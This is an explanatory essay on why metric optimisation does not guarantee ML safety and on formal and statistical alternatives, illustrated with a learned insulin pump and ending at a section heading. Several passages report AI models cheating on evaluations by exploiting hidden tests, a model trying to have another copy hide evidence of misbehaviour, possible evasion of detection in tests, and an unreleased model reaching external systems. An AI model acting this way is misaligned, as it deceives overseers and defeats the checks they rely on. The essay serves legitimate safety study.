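# Provable safety guarantees for machine learning systems, and alternatives to design by gradient search

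## How machine learning systems are built, and what a safety guarantee is

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a computer learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. It now recognises images, produces text, and helps drive cars and dose drugs. In the last two uses, a mistake can kill someone. Engineers have long used control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, to show in advance that a failure in an aircraft or car is extremely unlikely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a primer on AI safety that modern machine learning methods come with no such guarantee. This is largely because of the way people build these systems.

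### The usual recipe

The designer begins with a parameterised model, which is a formula with a fixed form and adjustable numbers, the parameters. A very small one for dosing insulin would be

dose = k × (glucose − 120) + b,

with two parameters, k and b. A neural network is a formula of the same general kind, except that it has thousands or billions of parameters and combines its inputs through many layers of sums and simple nonlinear functions.

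Next comes a metric, a single number that scores the model's behaviour on the data. Depending on the field, researchers call it the loss, the reward or the objective. A computer then improves the metric by gradient search. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the metric changes when that parameter alone moves a little. The computer changes all the parameters at once, by a small amount, in the direction that most improves the metric. For a metric M that ought to fall, one step is

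θ_new = θ − η ∇M(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, ∇M(θ) for the gradient and η for a small step size. Suppose that k is 0.020, that M is 30, and that the slope of M with respect to k is −400. With η = 0.00001 the step raises k by 0.004, to 0.024, and M should drop by about 400 × 0.004 = 1.6, to 28.4. The computer works out the slopes afresh and repeats, often millions of times. Nobody picks the final value of k for a reason; it is simply where the slopes led.

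Finally, the designer tests the model on data held back from the search, because a model with many parameters can fit the peculiarities of its training data and do badly on other data. This process does not require anyone to write down what the system must never do.

### A learned insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and many of them wear a pump that delivers it. A sensor reads glucose every few minutes, and software called the controller calculates the next dose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages eyes, nerves and kidneys over the years, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) within hours.

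Learned controllers of this kind exist. Some researchers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out doses and the search adjusts it to increase a reward. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a simulator with 300 virtual patients. The reward depends on blood glucose, with a penalty of 10,000 if glucose leaves the range from 10 to 600 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Other groups, whose work *GUIDE* (2026) surveys, learn a dosing policy from the records of past patients, which avoids experimenting on living ones. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials. In one of them, six adults spent a week using AIDANET, a pump controller in which a small neural network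 replaces the usual algorithm.

Suppose a pump designer's metric is the average distance between measured glucose and a target of 120 mg/dL, which is also the target of a classical controller in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025). The designer's specification, meaning a precise statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable, is that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL. Here are invented readings, in mg/dL, for two controllers over one day.

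| | 00:00 | 03:00 | 06:00 | 09:00 | 12:00 | 15:00 | 18:00 | 21:00 | Average distance from 120 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 118 | 124 | 115 | 126 | 64 | 121 | 125 | 117 | 10.25 | 64 |
| Controller B | 140 | 148 | 135 | 150 | 98 | 142 | 146 | 139 | 22.75 | 98 |

Controller A scores better on the metric because its average distance from the target is less than half of B's, but only B meets the specification. More frequent readings do not help, since a brief low is then an even smaller part of the average. A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day. Fifteen minutes at 50 mg/dL accounts for three of them, each 70 mg/dL from the target, which adds 3 × 70 / 288, or about 0.7 mg/dL, to the day's average distance.

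Doctors have the same difficulty with A1C, the standard laboratory test, which reflects average glucose over two to three months. The American Diabetes Association (2024), in *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*, notes that A1C does not measure variability or hypoglycaemia, and sets separate goals for lows. Most adults should spend less than 4 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1 per cent below 54. "Always above 70" is thus stricter than clinical practice. Somebody has to decide how strict to be, and people decide differently. In *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, 73 hospitals list a glucose level at which staff must urgently alert a physician about an adult; 51 of them set the lower limit below 54 mg/dL and one sets it at 70.

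### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a claim that a system meets a specification, together with an argument that others can check. To judge a guarantee, one needs to know its specification, the inputs or worlds it covers, its assumptions, its strength, its certificate and its trusted base. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) proves a short theorem about insulin dosing in which all six are easy to find.

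Their system consists of a learned dosing policy and a shield, a component that steps in when the policy's action could lead to an unsafe state. For each candidate dose the shield forecasts the patient's glucose over a coming window of time, and it permits the dose only if the lowest forecast value is at least 70 + ε mg/dL, where ε is a safety margin. The specification is that true glucose does not fall below 70 during the window. The assumption concerns the forecasts: with probability at least 1 − α, they do not exceed true glucose by more than ε at any moment in the window. The proof then takes one line. Whenever the forecasts stay within that error,

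true glucose ≥ forecast − ε ≥ (70 + ε) − ε = 70,

so a permitted dose keeps glucose at 70 or above with probability at least 1 − α. That probability is the strength of the claim. The certificate, the object whose checking establishes the guarantee, is in this case the proof itself.

The theorem covers only one window at a time. If α is 1 per cent and each window lasts two hours, the chance of at least one low across a day's twelve windows could be as high as 12 per cent. The theorem also covers only the doses that the shield permits. The shield that Kwon and colleagues built makes a flagged dose less likely but does not rule it out, and it suspends its forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecast errors near the boundary made it over-react. The theorem does not cover doses that reach the patient in either of these ways.

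A guarantee that an insulin pump never delivers more than half a unit when the sensor reads below 90 covers only the system's inputs and outputs, so it might be provable from the software alone. A guarantee that the patient's glucose stays above 70 also covers what happens in the patient's body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that proving this second kind of guarantee requires a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect the world.

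The trusted base is everything the proof does not check but that must be right for the guarantee to hold. It includes the sensor, the code that compares the forecast with the threshold, the motor that pushes the insulin, and the assumption about forecasts. Kwon and colleagues report a mean forecast error of 2.8 mg/dL over two hours in simulation, but an average does not show how often the error exceeds the 10 mg/dL margin that their shield uses. They also warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts. A long proof need not enlarge the trusted base much. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people have to trust the checker but do not have to read the proof.

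### How strong a guarantee is

The strongest guarantees hold in every case they cover. For the pump, one such guarantee might be that glucose in the model stays above 70 mg/dL for the next five hours, for every starting glucose from 90 to 250 mg/dL and every meal of up to 100 grams of carbohydrate. This guarantee doesn't depend on how likely any of those meals are.

A designer who cannot exclude every failure may still be able to bound its probability, for example

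P(glucose falls to 70 or below on a given day) ≤ 0.001.

The assumptions behind such a claim usually include a probability distribution over days. The claim also allows for some failures, since it can hold even if an average of ten out of 10,000 wearers have a low on any given day.

If the bound comes from a sample of observed days, that sample may have contained unusually few lows, so the claim also needs a confidence level. "With 95 per cent confidence, the daily probability of a low is at most 0.001" means that the method used to calculate the bound would give a false bound for at most 5 per cent of the samples it might have received. This 5 per cent is separate from the 0.001, which limits the probability of a low on any one day.

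The weakest guarantees hold only as data or computation grows without limit. For example, a program that simulates random days and counts the lows will converge on the right probability if it runs forever, but that guarantee alone doesn't limit how far off its estimate may be after a finite run. Dalrymple and colleagues include such asymptotic guarantees in their definition of a guaranteed safe system. But when they rank verification methods, they say strong guarantees need at least a formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite run. This stricter standard seems better for a device that somebody will wear next year.

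Strength in this sense is only one thing that matters. A proof that covers every meal up to 20 grams of carbohydrate is less useful to most patients than a bound of 0.001 over the meals people actually eat.

### Soundness, distribution shift and Knightian uncertainty

A verifier is a procedure that establishes or checks a guarantee. It is sound if it never certifies a system that violates the specification, but a sound verifier may still fail to certify a system that meets it. Suppose a pump must never let glucose fall below 70 mg/dL, and a verifier cannot compute the lowest glucose the pump could cause but can compute a lower bound on it. If the true lowest value is 76 mg/dL and the bound is 66, the verifier rejects a safe pump. If the bound is 72, the true value is at least 72 and the certificate is correct. A method that simulates 10,000 random days and certifies the pump if none of them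 contains a low is unsound, because the simulation may miss a day that would cause one, such as a day with a large dose and a skipped lunch. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects every pump is sound. Most of the difficulty lies in getting a sound verifier to accept a useful share of the systems that meet the specification.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which people train or test a system and those in which they use it. Kwon and colleagues measured its effect on simulated insulin dosing. They trained controllers with eight algorithms, each of which maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total of a safety cost below a limit. They trained on one virtual patient for each age group and type of diabetes, then tested on nine others with different insulin sensitivity and absorption. On the training patients, seven of the eight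 algorithms kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80 per cent of the time. On the new patients none did, and the time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40 per cent of the time for all patients. Training on one patient is a severe test, and a designer with data from hundreds would probably see a smaller drop. But enforcing a limit on expected cost in the training environment, however well, does not guarantee that the limit will hold in a different one. Using a system can also cause distribution shift. Dalrymple and colleagues mention human drivers who grow more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and a patient who comes to trust an insulin pump may likewise become careless about telling it about meals.

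Sometimes nobody can specify the right probability distribution. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that cannot be measured. Here, Knightian uncertainty means uncertainty described by a set of possible probabilities, because a single probability would overstate what is known. Suppose a pump wearer sometimes takes insulin for a meal and then does not eat it. This happens on somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent of days and causes low blood sugar one time in five, so the daily probability of low blood sugar from this cause is between 0.2 and 1 per cent. A designer who assumes the midpoint, 3 per cent of days, gets a probability of 0.6 per cent and concludes that the pump meets a limit of 0.7 per cent. But a guarantee that accounts for the uncertainty has to hold for every probability in the set, and this one fails at 1 per cent.

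The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues allows for this. Their world model returns a set of one or more probability distributions for each state and action. A wider set is more conservative, so fewer pumps pass. If the set includes every distribution over days, even the one in which the worst day always comes, a pump has to meet the bound on the probability of failure for every possible day.

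### Test scores and safety cases

Rodrigues and colleagues report that the adults who wore AIDANET spent on average 1.6 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL. This is well within the 4 per cent goal, but it amounts to more than two and a half hours a week, so a controller can do well by clinical standards and still violate the specification "always above 70". Even a figure of zero would have described only six people in one particular week. A guarantee that covers the next patient also includes an assumption about how patients resemble one another and a calculation of how much chance could have improved the result, neither of which is part of a test score.

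The same is true of red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a system misbehave. It can find failures for the developer to fix, but finding none may only mean that the testers missed something. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

A safety case is broader than a guarantee. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces it to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and gives the standard definition, which is roughly a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts test results, comparisons with a human or an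 existing system, and explanations of a model's behaviour as evidence, and it allows structured expert judgement where empirical evidence is incomplete. A guarantee may rely on judgement about whether to believe its assumptions, but its conclusion must follow from those assumptions without further judgement. A safety case can include a guarantee as evidence. The safety case for the pump might cite a proof that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL in a model of the body, along with an endocrinologist's opinion that the model still holds for someone who goes running after lunch.

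## Why optimising a metric does not by itself guarantee safety

A pump trained by gradient search may well be safe, but a good score does not establish that it is, for four reasons. The metric is a proxy for what people want. The training data do not determine how the system behaves in other situations. Theorems about gradient search concern the metric's value, not the function that the search finds. And testing can miss failures.

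### The metric is a proxy

An insulin pump designer cares about a patient's health over decades but has to optimise a proxy, or stand-in, that a computer can calculate, such as the average distance from a glucose target. According to Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop doing so once people try to optimise it.

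Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into mathematics. They consider problems with finitely many states and actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

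J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

When one reward function is the metric and another represents what people want, the two are unhackable if no move from one policy to another improves the score and makes the outcome worse. Unhackable pairs are of little interest when one function gives every policy the same value, or when both rank all policies in the same order.

Their main theorem is that no other kind exists if the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that every action probability can vary a little on its own. The set of all policies contains one. So does the set of policies that score within some fixed margin of the best score, so the theorem still applies if a designer considers only good policies.

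Optimising a slightly wrong metric can cause harm because expected reward is linear, meaning that it is the sum, over all states and actions, of each pair's reward times its expected number of visits. Suppose the true harm from a day on an insulin pump is H + 10L, where H is the number of minutes with high glucose and L the number with low glucose, and the designer's metric is H + 9L. A change of policy that removes 9.5 minutes of high glucose and adds one minute of low glucose lowers the metric by 0.5, which counts as an improvement, but raises the true harm by 0.5. Only a weight of exactly 10 on L rules out every such trade.

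For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable metric always exists, provided that at least two of the policies differ in how often they take each action in each state. In one of their examples, a robot either cleans or does not clean each of three rooms, which gives eight policies. If each room is worth 1 and the metric counts only the attic and the bedroom, no policy scores better than another while being worth less. If the metric counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning just the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. Even the first metric is hackable if policies can be random. A robot that cleans just the attic with probability 0.5, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 on average, while a robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

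The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because "hackable" means only that a harmful improvement exists, not that a search will find it. The definition also ignores the size of the harm, and it is symmetric, so a metric also counts as hackable if a policy change can lower it while raising the true reward. A dish-washing robot's metric is technically hackable because the robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a milder one, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The metric must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is the software already in the pump, such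 a metric is hackable only if fully optimising it would leave patients worse off than they are now.

### When optimisation lowers true value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimisation must eventually do harm. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, the metric includes only some of them, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. One example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the metric is revenue plus engagement quality. The table shows one possible course of the optimisation, with invented starting values and a floor of zero for every attribute.

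| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Metric | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest metric | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, the loss of diversity and well-being from each gain in the metric outweighs the benefit.

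Their theorem on how bad this can get assumes that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Optimisation then eventually lowers utility to any given level, provided that some attribute missing from the metric can fall low enough. The floor of zero in the table prevents a large loss. A pump whose metric counted only high readings would have no such limit, since more insulin would keep improving the metric while the patient's lows worsened, to the point of coma and death.

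The harm is avoidable in the model. If the system leaves every attribute outside the metric unchanged, gains in a suitable metric are real gains. People can also revise the metric as the world changes, which works if the system moves slowly and does not waste resources. If the system may waste resources, the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often optimisation backfires by generating thousands of small artificial problems, such as finding a way across a grid. For each problem, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and blended them into ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That percentage depends on how they drew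 the problems, so it is not an estimate for insulin pumps. It does suggest that the effect is common but not inevitable.

Optimising a metric can eventually lower the true reward, and the reason is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected visits to each state and action, and together these points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is an arrow, and a policy's reward rises as its point moves in the arrow's direction. Suppose the arrows for the metric and the true reward both have length 1 and are 40 degrees apart. While the search moves along the metric's arrow, each unit of distance adds 1 to the metric and cos 40° = 0.77 to the true reward. Then the point hits a face and has to slide along it. If the new direction is 60 degrees from the metric's arrow, on the side away from the true reward's arrow, it is 100 degrees from the true reward's arrow. Each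 unit of distance now adds cos 60° = 0.5 to the metric but cos 100° = −0.17 to the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture and prove that it prevents the fall. If the angle between the arrows is at most θ, the search should stop once the metric's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the metric's arrow. For 40 degrees the threshold is 0.64, so the search stops at the face, where the gain would be 0.5. The rule worked in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. Had the true arrow been on the other side of the metric's arrow, for example, the rule would still have stopped the search at the face, although sliding along it would have added cos 20° = 0.94 per unit to the true reward. The rule also relies on a correct bound on the angle. If the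 bound is too small, the result may be as bad as if the search had never stopped early.

A small error in the metric can cause a large loss. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the metric matches the true reward everywhere except at an intermediate step towards the goal, where it assigns a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a very long time, so the policy with the highest average score stays at the intermediate step.

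### What the training data leave open

Even a perfect metric can only score behaviour in the situations the data contain. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source.

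One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which someone stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both settings fit the early data equally well. But with D = 10 the model predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infectious at the peak, and with D = 2 about 4.5 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient search, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the search started.

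D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye using genetic data from mostly British people. The predictors differed in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they used. All did about equally well on other British people, but their accuracy varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. A predictor's rank in the British test was only weakly correlated with its rank in the non-British test (0.135, where 1 would mean perfect agreement). The researchers also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy on standard test images was 75.9 per cent, give or take 0.11 points, so that test gave no reason to choose one over another.

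An underspecified training procedure may return a good predictor on one run and a bad one on the next, with the same score. A flaw in the data is a different problem. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink improved predictions on the training data, so every training run would tend to go wrong in the same way.

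Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that stay competent in a new situation but pursue something other than the reward from training. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the network generally ran past it to the end of the level. To find out whether the network had learned to move right or to reach the final wall, they made the wall permeable. The network ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. In another experiment, the training reward was a yellow line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, the network went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

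The reward function in these experiments was correct, so a better metric would not have helped. A score could also make the failure look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent was mostly hitting the coin by accident on its way to the right.

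More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. However, these were small networks in simple games, and the researchers knew what to vary because they had created the confusion. The designer of an insulin pump may not know what to vary. If everyone in the training data eats dinner at about seven, a dosing network could learn to give insulin at seven instead of at meals. It would then give insulin to a nurse who works nights and is asleep at seven.

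### What convergence theorems cover

Theorems about gradient search do provide some assurance, but it is about the search. A standard one assumes that the gradient changes by at most c times the distance that the parameters move. With a step size of η = 1/c, each step lowers the metric M by at least |∇M|²/(2c), where |∇M| is the length of the gradient. The total drop over T steps cannot exceed the distance from the starting value to the lowest possible value, so at some step

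|∇M|² ≤ 2c(M_start − M_min)/T.

Suppose c is 10, the metric starts at 30 and cannot go below 0, and the search runs for 60,000 steps. The right-hand side is then 0.01, so at some step the gradient's length is at most 0.1. The metric is nearly flat there, but that point may be a good minimum, a poor one or not a minimum.

For metrics with a simple bowl shape, stronger theorems guarantee that the search approaches the lowest value. A designer would then know that the average distance from 120 mg/dL is almost as small as possible, but not whether glucose ever falls below 70. A perfect search would choose Controller A, which lets glucose fall to 64, over the safer Controller B.

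Mathematicians do know which function gradient search finds in some simple models. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a network whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose last layer alone learns. With more adjustable parameters than data points, many settings fit the training data perfectly, and gradient search starting from zero finds the one with the smallest parameters. Yet two such networks with different random first layers can have nearly the same error on ordinary data and still compute very different functions. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, roughly triples its error and barely affects the other. Knowing which function the search finds is therefore useful only if somebody also analyses that function.

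### What testing can miss

Suppose a pump causes a severe low on one day in 10,000. The probability that a 1,000-day test contains no severe low is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Statistical methods can use a test with no failures to bound the failure rate, but they assume that the test days resemble the days of use and that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The second assumption is reasonable for a pump but less so for a language model, which may be able to tell from its input that it is in a test.

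METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

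The measured horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts. Counting them as failures gives an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The model's rate of detected cheating was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same software. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating in its own documentation.

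METR's results show that Sol, a leading model in 2026, still raises its score in ways the metric's designers did not intend. The equivalent for the pump would be a controller that improves its glucose readings by recalibrating the sensor. The results come from a test, not training, so they do not directly show what Sol's training rewarded, and METR notes that task wording may affect how often a model cheats.

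A later model that cheated less would not necessarily be safer. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to evade detection.

### Is gradient search at fault?

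None of the results on proxies depends on gradients. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about how a search proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem holds for any optimisation algorithm, and Karwowski and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates the best policy from a full description of the problem. Evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, can also exploit a flawed metric. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation.

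Exhaustive search doesn't guarantee safety either. With 1,000 possible values for each of the two parameters in the small dosing formula, there are a million controllers, and a computer could try every one on past data and keep the one with the best score. This search uses no gradient and cannot get stuck in a local optimum, but it could still choose an unsafe controller. If a sound verifier first discards every controller it cannot certify, any controller that remains has a guarantee. A controller found by gradient search would have the same guarantee if the verifier accepted it.

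The objection that gradients are not the cause of the problem seems right in principle, because a guarantee requires an argument that others can check, however the system was selected. In practice, gradient search makes the problem harder. It needs slopes, and a requirement such as "glucose never falls below 70" provides hardly any, because it is either met or not, and a tiny change in a parameter usually makes no difference. Designers therefore replace the requirement with a smooth penalty, which is another proxy. Gradient search also makes it practical to train networks with billions of parameters, for which a checkable argument is much harder to find than for a formula with two parameters.

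### What developers offer in place of proof

Developers of the most capable models rely on policies, tests and restrictions on what a model can access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes such policies as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying these models acceptable, and counts twelve examples. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from released models and, in some cases, from internal models that might circumvent oversight. These policies commit a company to procedures, whereas a specification would have to define what the model itself must never do.

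Restrictions apply to the model's surroundings. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened permissions, network access and the isolation of its test environments in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while strengthening its safeguards. Isolation can be used without understanding the network's parameters, but the incident shows that it can fail.

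A safety case would combine evidence of this kind into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as nascent. METR's assessment of Sol illustrates what such an argument might contain. METR concludes that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Its own measurement was not robust, so it bases this conclusion on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR is also somewhat reassured that testers and OpenAI found misbehaviour, reasoning that any more dangerous tendencies would probably have been found too.

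These are sensible inferences, but they require judgement at every step, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

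## Guarantees from held-out data

When a system completes a test without failures, statistics can put an upper bound on how often it fails, though this does not prove that it is safe. The calculation depends on how the designer chose the system and where the test data came from, but not on how the system works inside, so it applies equally to a network with billions of parameters and a dosing formula with two.

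### How much a run of trials can show

Suppose a designer tests a finished pump controller on 1,000 independent days, and glucose falls below 70 mg/dL on 10 of them. The observed failure rate is 1 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how much higher the true rate could be. If every trial scores between 0 and 1 (here, 1 for a day with a low and 0 for a day without), then with probability at least 1 − δ

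true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of trials. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the last term is 0.039. The designer can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails on at most 4.9 per cent of days.

The inequality holds for any distribution of scores, so its margin is wide. When a trial can only pass or fail, the designer can instead calculate the failure rate at which 10 or fewer failures in 1,000 trials would happen just 5 per cent of the time. This exact calculation gives an upper bound of 1.7 per cent.

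The upper bound on a controller's failure rate is especially simple when there are no failures in testing. A controller with failure rate p completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability equals 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n, or 0.3 per cent after 1,000 days without a failure.

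A bound of one in a million requires about three million days without a failure, or 1,000 patients wearing the pump for more than eight years. If one failure occurs, the bound requires about 4.7 million days in total. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead would require 1.5 trillion days without a failure. A simulator makes it easier to run many trials, but the bound then applies only to simulated patients. Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability of such rare failures from a network's internals, without waiting for one to happen.

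These bounds assume that the designer settled on the controller before seeing the trials. Suppose the designer instead tries 20 controllers that all exceed the permitted failure rate, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If these chances are independent, at least one controller passes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A gradient search that keeps whatever scores best on the same data has this problem on a much larger scale.

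One remedy is to test the chosen controller on held-out data. Another is to divide δ equally among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.0025, and the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 trials grows from 3.9 to 5.5 percentage points. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, dividing it among the million possible settings of the small dosing formula raises the margin only to 9.2 points.

### Seldonian algorithms

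Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), build the safety test into the training algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the model it returns. The function g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. The user chooses g and δ, and may impose several such constraints at once. The user needs to know how to estimate g from data, but does not need to know its value for any model.

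For the pump, the user might set g to the probability of a low on a given day, minus 0.05, with δ = 0.05. Suppose the designer has records of 1,250 days and a simulator that can replay any controller on them. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. It splits the data. The regression algorithm in Thomas and colleagues puts 20 per cent into choosing a candidate and 80 per cent into testing it, which here means 250 days and 1,000 days.
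2. It searches for a candidate on the 250 days. The search optimises the usual metric, but only among controllers that it predicts will pass the test. The prediction is deliberately pessimistic, since a candidate that looks barely safe on the first part of the data will often fail on the second.
3. It computes an upper bound on g from the 1,000 days. If the candidate has lows on 11 of them, the Hoeffding bound on its failure rate is 4.97 per cent and it passes. With 12 lows the bound is 5.07 per cent and it fails.
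4. It returns the candidate if it passed, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

The search in step 2 can be an ordinary gradient search, as it was in Thomas and colleagues' regression experiments. The guarantee comes entirely from step 3, so it holds however badly the search goes.

"No solution found" is a harmless answer if the patient can keep using settings that a physician chose. It is less useful when someone has to make a new decision. An algorithm that always returns it is trivially Seldonian, so the guarantee matters only if the algorithm also returns models reasonably often.

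Like any confidence level, 1 − δ describes the procedure, not a particular result. A 95 per cent confidence level does not mean that a controller that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. If the search produced only unsafe candidates, the algorithm would return a controller at most 5 per cent of the time, but every controller it returned would be unsafe.

Hoeffding's inequality can require an impractical amount of data, so Thomas and colleagues also define quasi-Seldonian algorithms, which rely on reasonable but false assumptions. These algorithms usually use Student's t-test, which bases the margin on how much the sample varies and assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. For 10 failures in 1,000 trials it gives a bound of 1.5 per cent, slightly below the exact bound of 1.7. If there are no failures, the margin is zero because identical scores have no variation,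 so a single week without failures would give a bound of zero on the pump's failure rate. The t-test suits quantities that vary from day to day, such as average glucose, but not rare failures.

### Predicting grades and adjusting insulin

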